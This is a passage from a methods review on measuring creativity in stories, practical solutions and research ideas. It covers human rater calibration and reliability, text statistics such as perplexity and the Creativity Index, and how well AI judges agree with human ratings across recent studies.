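Comparing a hundred plots pairwise involves 4,950 possible pairs, so raters can usually judge only a sample. A choice between two plans also does not show whether either works. Pairs therefore suit studies that compare two systems on the same prompts, and scales suit studies that use a gate or rate several properties separately. Lu and colleagues had people judge pairs, while their AI judge scored plots from 1 to 5 on background, logic, development and originality.

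Anchors, the descriptions attached to points on a rating scale, help raters use the scale in the same way. Their wording also defines what is being rated. Hass and colleagues wrote "obvious" instead of "common" so that raters would not mark down an idea, such as decorating something with bricks, just because many people suggest it. An evaluator who defines novelty as rarity should instead put frequencies in the anchors.

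### Pilot ratings and calibration

Raters should practise on a small set first. In *Cognitive underpinnings of malevolent creativity*, raters had some training, independently scored 10% of the solutions, and scored the rest after the researchers had checked how well the raters agreed.

Training can also produce agreement that means very little. In *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, raters practised on word pairs and saw "incorrect" if, for example, they rated "glass-jaw" low for originality. High agreement after this kind of training partly shows that the raters have learned the researchers' taste.

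Having raters copy someone's taste is fine if that is the stated aim. Hennessey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dollinger and Shafran showed non-experts 16 drawings with the scores experts had given them. The non-experts' ratings of a new set of drawings then correlated at 0.91 with the experts' ratings. An evaluator with only a few hours of expert time could use this method and report whose judgement the raters were imitating.

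Otherwise, calibration should concentrate on what the question means. A practical routine is:

1. Raters score the pilot set alone, and the evaluator calculates their agreement before anyone talks.
2. The raters discuss the items they disagreed on most and explain how they understood the question.
3. The evaluator rewrites any wording that raters read in different ways, and leaves differences of opinion alone.
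4. Raters score a fresh pilot set with the new wording.
5. The evaluator keeps the pilot items out of the final set, and raters do not discuss the final scores.

### Hiding the source and matching the style

Raters respond to information about where a product came from even when it should not matter. In an experiment that Hennessey and colleagues describe, undergraduates rated collages by children and adults. One group received the artists' true ages, another reversed ages, and a third no ages. Both groups that received ages gave higher creativity ratings than the group that did not. Only six of the 33 judges who were asked said they had taken age into account.

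Lyu and colleagues found a similar effect with products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They gave 1,195 people a description of one of 15 products, sometimes with an extra sentence about its social or market context. A sentence about fashionability, brand or mass-market appeal raised creativity ratings for the same product. Evaluators should therefore remove authors' names, model names, dates, brands and any remarks about how popular or important an idea is.

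Style can also reveal the source of an answer. Rewriting every answer in one style helps with plans and research proposals, where the creativity lies in the mechanism. It would damage a story, because much of the creativity may be in the wording, so evaluators can instead match the stories' length and formatting and remove headings and titles.

Even for plans, rewriting can remove the detail that made an idea unusual or fix a gap in it. Two people can check for this by comparing about 30 originals with their rewritten versions. Judges can also guess the source of a sample of answers, as the experts did in Si and colleagues' study of research ideas. If they do much better than chance, the rewriting has not hidden the source.

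### How many raters

The usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items. The rest comes from differences between raters and from chance. A value of 0.30 for a single rater means that 30% of the variation comes from differences between the items.

Averaging several raters improves this share because their individual errors partly cancel out. If r is the share for one rater, the remainder is 1 − r, and averaging k raters divides that remainder by k. The reliability of the average is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to the Spearman–Brown formula:

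reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.30 and five raters, the formula gives 1.5 / 2.2 = 0.68. In Lyu and colleagues' study, three trained raters scored 1,103 ideas for creativity from 1 to 7. Reliability was 0.45 for a single rater and 0.71 for the average of the three, as the formula predicts.

| Reliability of one rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | Raters needed for 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
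| 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 18 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 3 |

Hennessey and colleagues treat a reliability of 0.70 as acceptable in most cases. Experts' agreement on the novelty of research ideas is only about 0.25, so reaching 0.70 would take seven reviewers per idea.

Studies should report reliability for both a single rater and the panel's average, because a large panel can make weak agreement look strong. They should also say whether their measure counts it as disagreement when some raters score more generously than others. "Consistency" measures ignore these differences, which is reasonable only if every rater scores every item.

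### A worked example: AI teams and human teams

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, used most of these steps in a large comparison:

1. They gave six problems to 114 human teams of three or six people, with each team attempting three. The problems included plastic waste, staff turnover and an imaginary pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". Each team had up to 12 minutes to agree on one idea per problem.
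2. They gave the same problems to teams of three or six AI agents, built on models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. All the teams, human and AI, knew that their ideas should be novel and useful.
3. GPT-4.1 rewrote every idea in plain language, in the third person and in under 100 words, leaving out brand names and jargon.
4. Five trained judges scored a pilot set of 80 ideas for each problem and met to agree on shared anchors.
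5. The judges scored all the ideas, mixed together in random order, for novelty and usefulness on 10-point scales. An irrelevant idea got 0.
6. For each problem, the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied novelty by usefulness.

| Average score | Human teams (341 ideas) | AI teams (4,541 ideas) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.309 | 0.532 |
| Usefulness | 0.569 | 0.583 |
| Creativity (novelty × usefulness) | 0.151 | 0.297 |

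AI ideas scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on creativity than human ideas, which is a very large difference. The average AI idea almost reached 0.31, the cutoff for the top 5% of human ideas. Nearly all of the gap came from novelty, since the difference in usefulness was small enough to be chance. How the two scores are combined therefore matters little here, and adding them instead of multiplying gave a difference of 1.37 standard deviations.

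The reliability of the five judges' average ratings, averaged over the six problems, was 0.83 for novelty and 0.75 for usefulness. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single judge's ratings would have had a reliability of about 0.49 for novelty and 0.38 for usefulness, so one judge would not have been enough.

The judges also seem to have distinguished novelty from usefulness. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation between the two of about −0.5 for the AI ideas and −0.6 for the human ones. If the judges had scored a single general impression twice, the correlation would have been strongly positive, as it was for the experts who rated short stories for Ismayilzada and colleagues. The negative correlations suggest that both groups faced a similar trade-off between novelty and usefulness, and that the AI teams did better because their ideas were more novel to begin with. Hu and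 colleagues say instead that AI teams largely overcame the trade-off that limited human teams.

Scoring novelty and usefulness separately also helped in comparing the AI results with each other. Giving every GPT-4.1 agent in a team the same persona lowered novelty from 0.541 to 0.461 and raised usefulness from 0.534 to 0.587, but the creativity score fell only slightly, from 0.269 to 0.258.

All five judges saw the ideas in the same order, although the Consensual Assessment Technique requires a different order for each judge. Each judge gave about 10,000 scores, and if they all grew tired or stricter at the same point, this would have raised the measured agreement between them. It should not have favoured the human or the AI ideas much, because the two were mixed together.

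The judges rated each solution's novelty relative to the other solutions, about 93% of which came from AI systems. A typical human idea should have stood out in such a pool, so this comparison probably helped the human teams, if it helped anyone.

The AI teams were compared with volunteers, many of them students, who had 12 minutes per problem, so the results don't show how the teams would do against professionals. The usefulness ratings were also predictions. In Si and colleagues' follow-up study, the AI ideas lost their early advantage when researchers carried them out, and the same could happen to plans for reducing plastic waste.

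### What high agreement does not prove

Hennessey and colleagues hold that agreement among suitable judges makes a creativity score valid. If such judges independently agree that a product is highly creative, then by definition it is. But Kaufman and colleagues argue that high agreement shows only that the ratings aren't random, and that expert judges may still use inappropriate standards, misunderstand the instructions or have a biased agenda.

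Their own experiment supports this. Ten published poets and 106 students rated 205 very short science-fiction poems for creativity from 1 to 6, using their own sense of the word. The students' average rating was more reliable than the poets' (0.935 against 0.832), but only because there were so many students. The reliability was 0.575 for ten students and works out at about 0.12 for a single student, compared with 0.33 for a single poet.

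The students' average ratings correlated at only 0.22 with the poets'. Given how reliable both panels were, the correlation would have been about 0.88 if they had been judging the same property. Adding students would have made their average more stable but no closer to the poets' ratings.

Raters can also agree because they all respond to something irrelevant, such as polish. Suppose that 20% of the variation in single ratings reflects creativity, 10% reflects polish and 70% is chance. The reliability of one rater is 0.30, because the formula counts polish as a real difference between items. Averaging 100 raters increases the reliability to 0.98, but creativity accounts for only 65% of the variation in the average.

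An evaluator can check whether polish is influencing creativity scores by having a separate group rate polish and measuring how much of the creativity score those ratings predict. The consensual assessment technique includes ratings of technical quality for this purpose. In Amabile's collage studies, technical quality was usually unrelated to creativity, but Hennessey and colleagues accept that the two may be hard to separate in some fields.

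### Model instructions for the three tasks

Lu and colleagues gave raters short instructions that left out value for two of the three tasks. The improved versions below take longer to answer, and evaluators should pilot them like any others.

For stories, a weak instruction is "How creative is this story, from 1 to 10?" Raters could reward the prose, the ending or their own enjoyment, and nothing tells them what to compare the story with. An improved version, for regular readers of short fiction, is:

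> This plot stops before its final scene. Write one sentence saying how you think it will end, then read the final scene.
>
> 1. How much of the ending did you foresee? (1 = all of it, 3 = about half, 5 = none of it)
> 2. How many stories do you know with the same central situation? (many, several, one or two, none)
> 3. Looking back, does the ending follow from what came before? (yes, partly, no)
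> 4. How much did you enjoy the story? (1 = not at all, 5 = very much)

Surprise and novelty count only if the answer to question 3 is "yes" or "partly". The creativity score doesn't include enjoyment, but asking about it lets raters record that they liked the story, which may keep their liking it from influencing their other answers.

For practical problems, a weak instruction is "Which solution is more unconventional?" It ignores whether the plan works. An improved version is:

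> You have only the objects on the list.
>
> 1. Would this plan achieve the goal? (yes, no, cannot tell) If not, stop here.
> 2. Imagine 100 adults with the same problem and the same objects. How many would try this plan first? (50 or more, 20 to 49, 5 to 19, fewer than 5)
>
> Judge the plan and ignore how well the writer explains it.

Raters may be poor at guessing what 100 other people would do, so the evaluator should give a few of the problems to 100 people and compare their answers with the raters' estimates.

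For research ideas, a weak instruction is "Rate the novelty and contribution of this idea from 1 to 10." It combines two properties in one number and lets reviewers rely on memory. An improved version, for researchers in the field, is:

> Spend at least 20 minutes searching for work published before 1 June 2026, including work that uses a different name for the same method. Link to the closest paper you find. Then answer three questions. (1) How much does the idea add to that paper? (1 = nothing, 3 = the same method on a new problem, 5 = a method or claim that the paper does not contain) (2) If the idea works as described, what would change for researchers in this field? (1 = nothing, 3 = how people work on this topic, 5 = how people work on many topics) (3) How likely is the idea to work? (0% to 100%) Do not lower your answers to questions 1 and 2 because you doubt that the idea will work.

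Question 3 gives reviewers a place for their doubts.

### Signs that an instruction has failed

An evaluator can check for most of these problems during the pilot:

- A planted absurd answer, such as a plan that cannot work, gets a high creativity score.
- Scores for two different properties have a correlation above about 0.8. Raters may be scoring one general impression, and the simplest remedy is to give each property to different people. In *The Effect of Problem Construction on Team Process and Creativity*, two raters scored originality and three scored quality.
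- Scores crowd into one part of the scale. Kaufman and colleagues told raters to spread the poems evenly over the six levels, which would give an average of 3.5, but the students averaged 4.47.
- Longer answers get higher scores even when they contain the same idea.
- Raters' comments give reasons that are not in the definition, such as "it flows well" for a question about novelty.
- The same answer, shown twice some distance apart, gets clearly different scores from the same rater.
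- Single-rater agreement stays below about 0.2 after the evaluator has clarified the wording. The raters may have no shared standard for the property, and a bigger panel would only give a steadier average of different tastes.

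## Replacing human raters with text statistics and AI judges

Few evaluators can afford to collect as many human ratings as Hu and colleagues did each time a new model comes out, so many use a cheaper substitute, such as a text statistic or an AI judge. A text statistic is a number that a program computes from the words of an answer without judging it. Text statistics cost almost nothing and give the same result every time, but they measure wording or variety, which may have little to do with creativity. An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares answers. It can answer the same question as a human rater, so the main doubt is whether it gives similar answers.

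### Four text statistics

Perplexity summarises the probabilities that a language model gives to each word of a text. For a text of N tokens, which are words or parts of words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4, as if the model had chosen each token from four equally likely ones. Using perplexity as a creativity score equates creativity with unexpected wording, so a fresh metaphor and a typing error both raise the score.

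The Creativity Index treats creativity as not reusing other people's phrases. For each phrase length L, a program finds the share of a text's words that do not belong to any phrase of L or more words found in a large sample of web text. The index combines these shares over a range of lengths. Suppose the first six words of a ten-word sentence appear together in the sample and nothing else matches. The share is 0.4 for L = 5 and L = 6 and 1 for L = 7, so the average over lengths 5 to 7 is 0.6. Over lengths 5 to 11, it is 0.83. Including longer phrases pushes scores towards 1 because long phrases rarely recur word for word.

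Studies also combine the shares differently. Lu and colleagues, who built the three labelled sets of plots, solutions and papers, average them over lengths 5 to 7. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi) adds them up over lengths 5 to 12, so its index can reach 8 and its scores are not comparable with those of Lu and colleagues.

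Creativity can also be measured as grammatical variety, using syntactic templates. A program labels each word with its part of speech and finds label sequences that recur often, such as determiner, noun, verb, determiner, adjective, noun. These sequences are the templates. One measure is the share of texts that contain at least one common template. Another is the size of the label sequence divided by its compressed size. Repetitive sequences compress well, so a high ratio means little variety.

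Semantic entropy measures how many different ideas a model considers, which makes it a form of set-level diversity. Researchers first used it to detect made-up answers to factual questions, since a model that gives many conflicting answers is probably guessing. Sen, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, adapted it to tasks that have many good answers. The model solves a problem one step at a time, and at each step:

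1. The model writes ten possible next steps.
2. A smaller model sorts them into groups, putting two steps together if each implies the other.
3. A program adds up the probabilities of the steps in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. This gives each group a probability P(c).
4. The entropy is −Σ P(c) × ln P(c), and the model continues from its most probable step.

The model's score is the average over all steps. Ten equally likely steps that all differ in meaning score ln 10 = 2.30, and ten rewordings of one step score 0. As with other measures that compare a model only with its own answers, a model can score high even if all its ideas are commonplace.

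### Statistics compared with labels and ratings

Lu and colleagues tested three of these statistics and an AI judge on their labelled sets. Their average results were:

| Measure | Human plots | AI plots | Unconventional solutions | Conventional solutions | Accepted papers | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 7.03 | 7.36 | 13.98 | 14.11 | 8.62 | 8.50 |
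| Texts with a common template | 77.3% | 96.7% | 38.7% | 31.9% | 54.6% | 63.2% |
| Compression ratio | 5.47 | 6.03 | 6.16 | 6.15 | 5.68 | 5.66 |
| AI judge | 2.69 | 2.02 | 3.02 | 2.60 | 2.84 | 2.85 |

The Creativity Index separated human plots from AI plots by about three standard deviations, but it did not separate the solutions or the papers. Perplexity failed on all three sets, with gaps of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Templates were less common in human plots and accepted papers, as they should be if their absence indicates creativity, but they were more common in unconventional solutions.

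Even the index's success with plots is hard to interpret, because a measure can match the authorship labels just by detecting AI prose. The human half contains no well-known films, which probably raised its scores, and the models may have learned from text much like the web sample. The gap also depends on phrase length. With the Pile as the reference, it was 0.18 for five-word phrases alone and 0.05 for lengths 5 to 11.

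Text statistics can depend heavily on wording. Lu and colleagues scored three written versions of the same film plots, taken from Wikipedia and two film-summary websites. A measure of plot creativity should hardly change between versions, but the share of texts with a common template was 70% for one source, 85% for another and 5% for the third. The AI judge's average score stayed between 2.65 and 2.85.

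Measuring concepts instead of phrases did not reliably separate creative from uncreative texts. Lu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash extract the five most distinct concepts from each text and averaged the semantic distances between them. On samples of 30 creative and 30 uncreative texts per task, creative and uncreative solutions both scored 0.402, and rejected papers scored slightly higher than accepted ones.

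Tutone and colleagues (August 2026) compared the statistics with ratings of individual stories, which avoids the problem of authorship labels. They took 100 human stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had 115 people rate the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions, such as surprise, originality, value and overall creativity. Most correlations between a statistic and a human rating fell between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with creativity and at most 0.11 with any other dimension. Stories with higher perplexity tended to get slightly lower ratings, especially for effectiveness (−0.23). The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive grammar and elaboration (richness of detail).

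Two features of this study probably weakened the correlations. Each story received only about 2.2 ratings, so the averages contain a lot of individual taste. Readers could also choose an Italian translation, and 105 of the 115 were native speakers of Italian, so many may not have read the words that the formulas scored. That could hide a real link between English phrasing and readers' impressions, but it is a weaker explanation if the index is meant to measure ideas, since translation preserves them.

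A much larger study of research ideas found the same result. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from scientists, who judged AI-written hypotheses based on their own recent preprints. In 5,000 pairs where a scientist had rated one hypothesis as more novel than the other, rare phrases, perplexity and semantic distance each identified the more novel one about as often as guessing would.

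Perplexity and phrase rarity are therefore poor substitutes for a creativity rating, which fits Saakyan and colleagues' finding that professional writers judged that most phrases rare on the web were not creative. The statistics are still useful for narrower tasks, such as finding copied passages or stock sentences. In the AI plots, Lu and colleagues repeatedly found sentences in which a character's life or journey "takes a turn when" something happens.

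### How wording changes an AI judge's verdict

Lu and colleagues tried several ways of prompting AI judges and reported the best, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an analysis and then scored each aspect against a rubric. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. All four models came out in 2024 or early 2025, so the judges tested are now nearly two years old or older.

To combine novelty with value, Lu and colleagues counted a plot as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only 3 of the 150 human plots and none of the AI plots passed, so the accuracy in telling them apart was 0.51. For papers, the threshold was 3 out of 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution. Of the 513 accepted papers, 218 passed, as did 180 of the 513 rejected ones, so the accuracy in separating accepted from rejected papers was 0.54.

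The 0.51 reflects the threshold more than the judge's ability to rank plots. If the scores in each half follow a bell curve with the published spread, a random human plot would outscore a random AI plot about 76% of the time. The same estimate for solutions is 62%. For papers, the averages are equal, so a different threshold would hardly help. The judge's contribution scores for papers also correlated only weakly with the reviewers' (0.16).

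The judge's verdicts on solutions were also unstable. When Lu and colleagues changed the question from whether a solution was "conventional" to whether it was "unconventional", about 20% of the verdicts contradicted each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also evaluated 20 solutions three times each and gave the same judgement all three times for only 40% of them. More than half of those consistent judgements were wrong. With only 20 solutions, the 95% interval for the 40% figure is 19% to 64%, so the exact rate is uncertain, but one run is not enough.

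An AI judge can also appear to recognise creativity when it has memorised the outcome. Lu and colleagues gave 74 of the ICLR 2024 papers to judges whose training data ended at different dates. In their table of group averages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose data ran to October 2024, rated accepted papers above rejected ones in 9 of 14 groups. The three OpenAI models, whose data ended in October 2023, did so in two or three groups. Claude may be the better judge, but its training data may also have included ICLR's decisions.

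Newer judges are still sensitive to wording. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on submissions to ICLR 2026, whose reviews came out after the models' training data ended. The test used only papers whose reviewers agreed in their written reviews on whether the idea was original, and whose ratings were in the top or bottom tenth of their area. The judges classified ideas one at a time and were scored by macro-F1, which works roughly like accuracy but gives equal weight to original and unoriginal ideas.

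Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.5 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 scored 66.6. Removing the prompt's warning against trivial contributions lowered Opus 4.6's score by 6.7 points and raised GPT-5.4's by 10. Giving the judge five abstracts of related work raised GPT-5.4's score by 6 points and left Opus 4.6's almost unchanged. Small changes of wording had an even larger effect when judges compared two ideas. Telling them that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change their verdict on more than half of the pairs. The same judges would probably do worse on ordinary submissions, since the researchers had selected the clearest cases.

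### High scores for AI text

Tutone and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from late 2024, as their judge. It scored each of the 11 dimensions in a separate call, so that a good score for fluency could not raise the score for originality. It gave all 100 AI stories 5 out of 5 on several dimensions, including creativity, originality and value, and gave the human stories an average of 4.90 for creativity. Human readers rated the two groups similarly, with averages of 3.27 for the AI stories and 3.16 for the human ones.

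If a judge gives every story nearly full marks, its scores can't separate good stories from bad ones. The scores varied more for the human stories, but even there they agreed only weakly with the readers' scores. Tutone and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and usually gives smaller numbers than an ordinary correlation. Tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

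The judge's creativity ratings also seem to have measured something different from the readers'. The readers' ratings were most closely related to novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity, while the judge's were most closely related to elaboration and had no link to surprise. Llama even gave slightly lower surprise scores to the stories that were hardest for it to predict.

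Bao and colleagues found a similar pattern in science when they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research the same rubric as the scientists. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension. The models scored almost every idea in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. For novelty, DeepSeek R1 gave AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 out of 9 and the human authors' hypotheses 6.20. Gemini gave them 6.67 and 4.36.

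The scientists rated only AI hypotheses, so this study can't show whether they would have shared the preference. In Si and colleagues' 2024 study, experts who did not know the source also rated AI research ideas as more novel than human ones. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) directly compared AI judges with domain experts on research questions. The AI judges heavily favoured questions written by models over those taken from real papers. The experts sharply disagreed, preferring the human questions because they were broader and less obvious. When the models were asked specifically how narrow each question was, their answers strongly matched the experts' views on obviousness. Asking AI judges a more specific question may therefore fix part of the problem.

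### Which standards AI judges apply

To study why AI judges and people disagree, Lyu and colleagues (July 2026) had six models rate the importance of each of the 26 standards that people use. The models were GPT-4.1 mini, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek V3, ERNIE 3.5-8K, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, several of which are small, cheap versions. On average, they rated 17 standards as important. GPT and Grok each rated 20 as important, and Gemini rated 11. The 17 included all the novelty standards but only one of the five concerning social and market context.

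The six models then rated the ideas that the study's three trained raters had scored. The models' average rating correlated with the human average at 0.50. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 (Claude and Gemini) to 0.52 (GPT). Models that accepted more standards agreed better with people, but with only six models the cause could be something else, such as general ability.

The best model's correlation with the average human rating was 0.50. Given the reliability of the human ratings, one more trained rater of the same quality would have reached about 0.57, so the model was nearly as good as one extra person. The average of six such people would have reached about 0.77, but the average of six models did worse than GPT alone. The models probably share many of the same errors, so a panel of AI judges is much less useful than its size suggests.

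An AI judge's disagreement with people isn't always a fault. In the Kickstarter experiment, the extra sentence about social or market context raised people's creativity ratings by 0.18 points on average and the models' by only 0.01. None of the six models changed its ratings significantly. A sentence about fashionability had the largest effect on people, 0.33 points. The standard definition of creativity doesn't count fashionable products as more creative, so by that definition the models handled this information better. A company choosing a product to launch might prefer the human ratings, though.

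### Human agreement on breadth and task success

The most favourable results for automatic scoring come from Sen and colleagues' July 2026 paper at ACL, a leading language-technology conference. The team automated separate measurements of breadth of ideas and success at the task rather than asking for a single creativity score.

Three annotators compared GPT-4o and two versions of Qwen3 32B on 50 practical problems from MacGyver, looking at five solutions from each model and choosing the model with the broader, more varied ideas. Semantic entropy agreed with their majority choices at a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for a simple measure based on embeddings and 0.34 to 0.37 for measures based on repeated words. With only 150 comparisons, semantic entropy's lead over the embedding measure could easily be chance. Agreement fell to 0.48 when Sen and colleagues calculated entropy along five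 solution paths, the number the annotators saw, instead of the single most probable one.

Semantic entropy also makes it hard to distinguish models. On MacGyver, 14 models scored between 1.96 and 2.19, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten samples. These scores are equivalent to choosing among about seven to nine equally likely ideas at each step. Vicuna 7B, a small model from 2023, tied for the highest entropy but scored only 0.22 for overall task success. GPT-4o had lower entropy, at 2.08, but scored 0.63 for success. Semantic entropy is reasonable evidence of variety if evaluators report task success alongside it.

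To judge task success, Sen and colleagues used three agents that analyse the problem, the solution and the criterion, then discuss them and give a yes-or-no verdict. On 50 MacGyver solutions, the agents running on GPT-4o matched the majority verdict of five annotators 84.7% of the time. Individual annotators matched it 80.0% to 84.7% of the time, with a small advantage because their own votes counted towards the majority. A single GPT-4o prompt matched it 64.7% of the time, and the same agents running on the weaker GPT-4o mini matched it 55.3% of the time.

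These verdicts concern feasibility, safety and effectiveness, so they support automating the value half of the definition for practical problems, but they are not evidence that the agents can recognise a novel solution. Sen and colleagues also applied the method to research ideas but did not check those results against human judgments, because that would have required specialist annotators.

### Why the findings conflict

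| What the AI judge rated | AI judge | Agreement with people | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects (Moon and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.57 to 0.64 | 0.67 to 0.84 between raters |
| Workplace and environmental ideas (Lyu and colleagues) | Six models | 0.41 to 0.52 | About 0.57 for one more rater (estimate) |
| Creativity of human stories (Tutone and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | About 0.35 (estimate from tau) | 2.2 ratings per story |
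| Research hypotheses (Bao and colleagues) | Three models | At most 0.35 | Ratings by the papers' authors |
| Task success on practical problems (Sen and colleagues) | Team of GPT-4o agents | 84.7% of verdicts | 80.0% to 84.7% |

AI judges agree best with people on short answers. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings for OCSAI, a scorer trained on answers people had already rated. Answers to the Alternative Uses Task range from obvious to bizarre, and a language model's training text contains plenty of evidence about which uses are common. Longer and more complicated work is harder to judge. According to *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026), one AI judge reached a tau of 0.49 with people on the Alternative Uses Task, above the 0.39 between people, but another had a correlation of only 0.31 with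 people on a complex task with several steps. A tau of 0.49 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.70, so the gap between the two results is larger than it looks.

The strength of the judge model only partly explains how well it performs. In Sen and colleagues' study, the same procedure did little better than guessing with one model and reached human level with a better one. But in Sternlicht and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 scored 75.2 on the human-written ideas and the newer GPT-5.4 only 66.6. Most of the pessimistic results come from old or small judges, so they don't rule out that the strongest current models do better on stories. There is some evidence that they do better on research ideas, since GPT-6 Astra agreed with the InsightPro study's experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

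Studies that favour AI judges also tend to test only one prompt wording. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 agreed with annotators about which of two research proposals was more original in 43 of 60 comparisons. That is about 72%, with a 95% interval of about 59% to 82%, which is better than guessing. Sternlicht and colleagues often changed verdicts by rewording the prompt, so the figure may not hold for another wording.

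On this evidence, a checked AI judge can reasonably replace human raters for scoring short answers about uses for objects and for judging whether a practical plan works. It can help sort research ideas, but people should make the final comparisons. The available results do not support replacing human readers for stories, and a judge that favours AI prose is especially risky for comparing AI writers with human ones.

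### Validating a judge before using it

1. Fix the model version, prompt and settings, and give the judge the same question and scale as the raters. A later change to any of these creates a new judge that needs its own check.
2. Collect about 150 outputs like those the judge will score, from every system in the comparison. Published human work is not enough, because Sternlicht and colleagues found that judges behaved differently on AI-generated ideas. Add some planted nonsense and some copied answers.
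3. Have at least three people rate every output without seeing the judge's scores. Use half of the outputs to improve the prompt and the other half for the reported result.
4. Correlate each person's ratings with the average of the other people's, then correlate the judge's ratings with the same averages. If the judge falls within the human range, it is about as good as one rater.
5. Run the judge three times, reverse the question, swap the order of pairs and rewrite some answers in another style. Count how many verdicts change.
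6. Compare the judge's average error for each system, for human and AI authors, and for long and short answers.

The sample size limits how much step 4 can establish. With all 150 outputs, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.49 to 0.69. With only 20 outputs, the interval is about 0.21 to 0.82, which is too wide to distinguish a useless judge from an excellent one.

Reading the judge's explanations does not replace these steps. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested language models on 1,381 research ideas that experts had judged. The models' reasoning was often similar to the experts', but their novelty scores were not consistently accurate.

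Step 6 matters most when the purpose is to rank systems. Suppose people give stories by models A and B the same average, 3.2 out of 5, while the AI judge gives A 4.4 and B 3.9. The judge could rank each model's stories as well as a person would and still wrongly place A ahead of B.

An evaluator can use human ratings to correct for this kind of bias. Suppose the judge has scored 1,000 stories by each model, and people have rated 75 of each. On those 75, the judge scored A's stories an average of 1.2 points higher than people did, and B's 0.7 points higher. Subtracting these gaps from the judge's averages gives 3.2 for both models. If the gap between judge and people varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 0.9, each corrected average has a margin of error of about 0.2 points. Having the judge score another 10,000 stories would hardly reduce that margin. A much more precise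 comparison would require more human ratings or a judge whose errors vary less.

If no prompt produces an AI judge that passes the check against human ratings, training a judge on human ratings may work better. Bao and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-14B on scientists' preferences between hypotheses, and it beat leading judge models by up to 27% and exceeded the agreement between reviewers. A trained judge learns the preferences of the people who supplied the ratings, so reports of its scores need to describe those people as they would a human panel. The judge also needs to be checked again whenever evaluators add a system whose style was not among the rated examples.

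## Comparing creativity scores across the three tasks

An evaluator who has checked a judge or a panel for each task ends up with three scores per model, one each for stories, practical problems and research ideas. The obvious next step is to average them and report that model A is more creative than model B. The average means something only if the three scores measure the same property on compatible scales, and six things get in the way:

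- The questions name different properties. Lu and colleagues asked raters how predictable a plot was, how unconventional a solution was and how much a paper contributed.
- The references differ. A rater compares a plot with the stories they know, a repair with what most people would do, and a research idea with a published literature.
- Value enters in different ways. The instruction for plots ignored it, CreativeMath filters out wrong solutions before it scores novelty, and a contribution score builds importance into the question.
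- Labels stand in for creativity: human authorship for plots and acceptance for papers.
- Scales and raters differ. A 4 out of 5 from volunteers and a 6 out of 10 from researchers have no common unit.
- General ability raises many of the scores. A model that follows instructions closely and makes few mistakes will usually get better marks, however ordinary its ideas.

General ability tends to make scores on the three tasks agree, while the other five explanations tend to make them disagree. Neither agreement nor disagreement shows much about creativity until the evaluator has accounted for these explanations.

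The wording of the questions alone can determine which model wins. Suppose two models each produce 1,000 outputs per task, and reliable raters record which outputs are novel and which are also good, meaning that the plot makes sense, the plan works or the research question matters.

| Task | Novel, model A | Novel, model B | Novel and good, model A | Novel and good, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
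| Stories | 60% | 45% | 30% | 40% |
| Practical problems | 50% | 35% | 15% | 28% |
| Research ideas | 40% | 30% | 10% | 18% |

Lu and colleagues' wording roughly corresponds to the "novel" columns for stories and practical problems and to the "novel and good" columns for research. On those columns, model A wins two of the three tasks and has the higher average, 40% to 33%. With the same outputs, model B wins all three tasks if each is scored on whether an output is novel and good, while model A wins all three if each is scored only on novelty.

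### Measurement invariance

Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance. A test has it across two groups when people with the same amount of the measured property get the same average score in both groups. An arithmetic test full of long word problems lacks it across native speakers and recent immigrants, because immigrants who struggle with the language will score lower than native speakers who are equally good at arithmetic.

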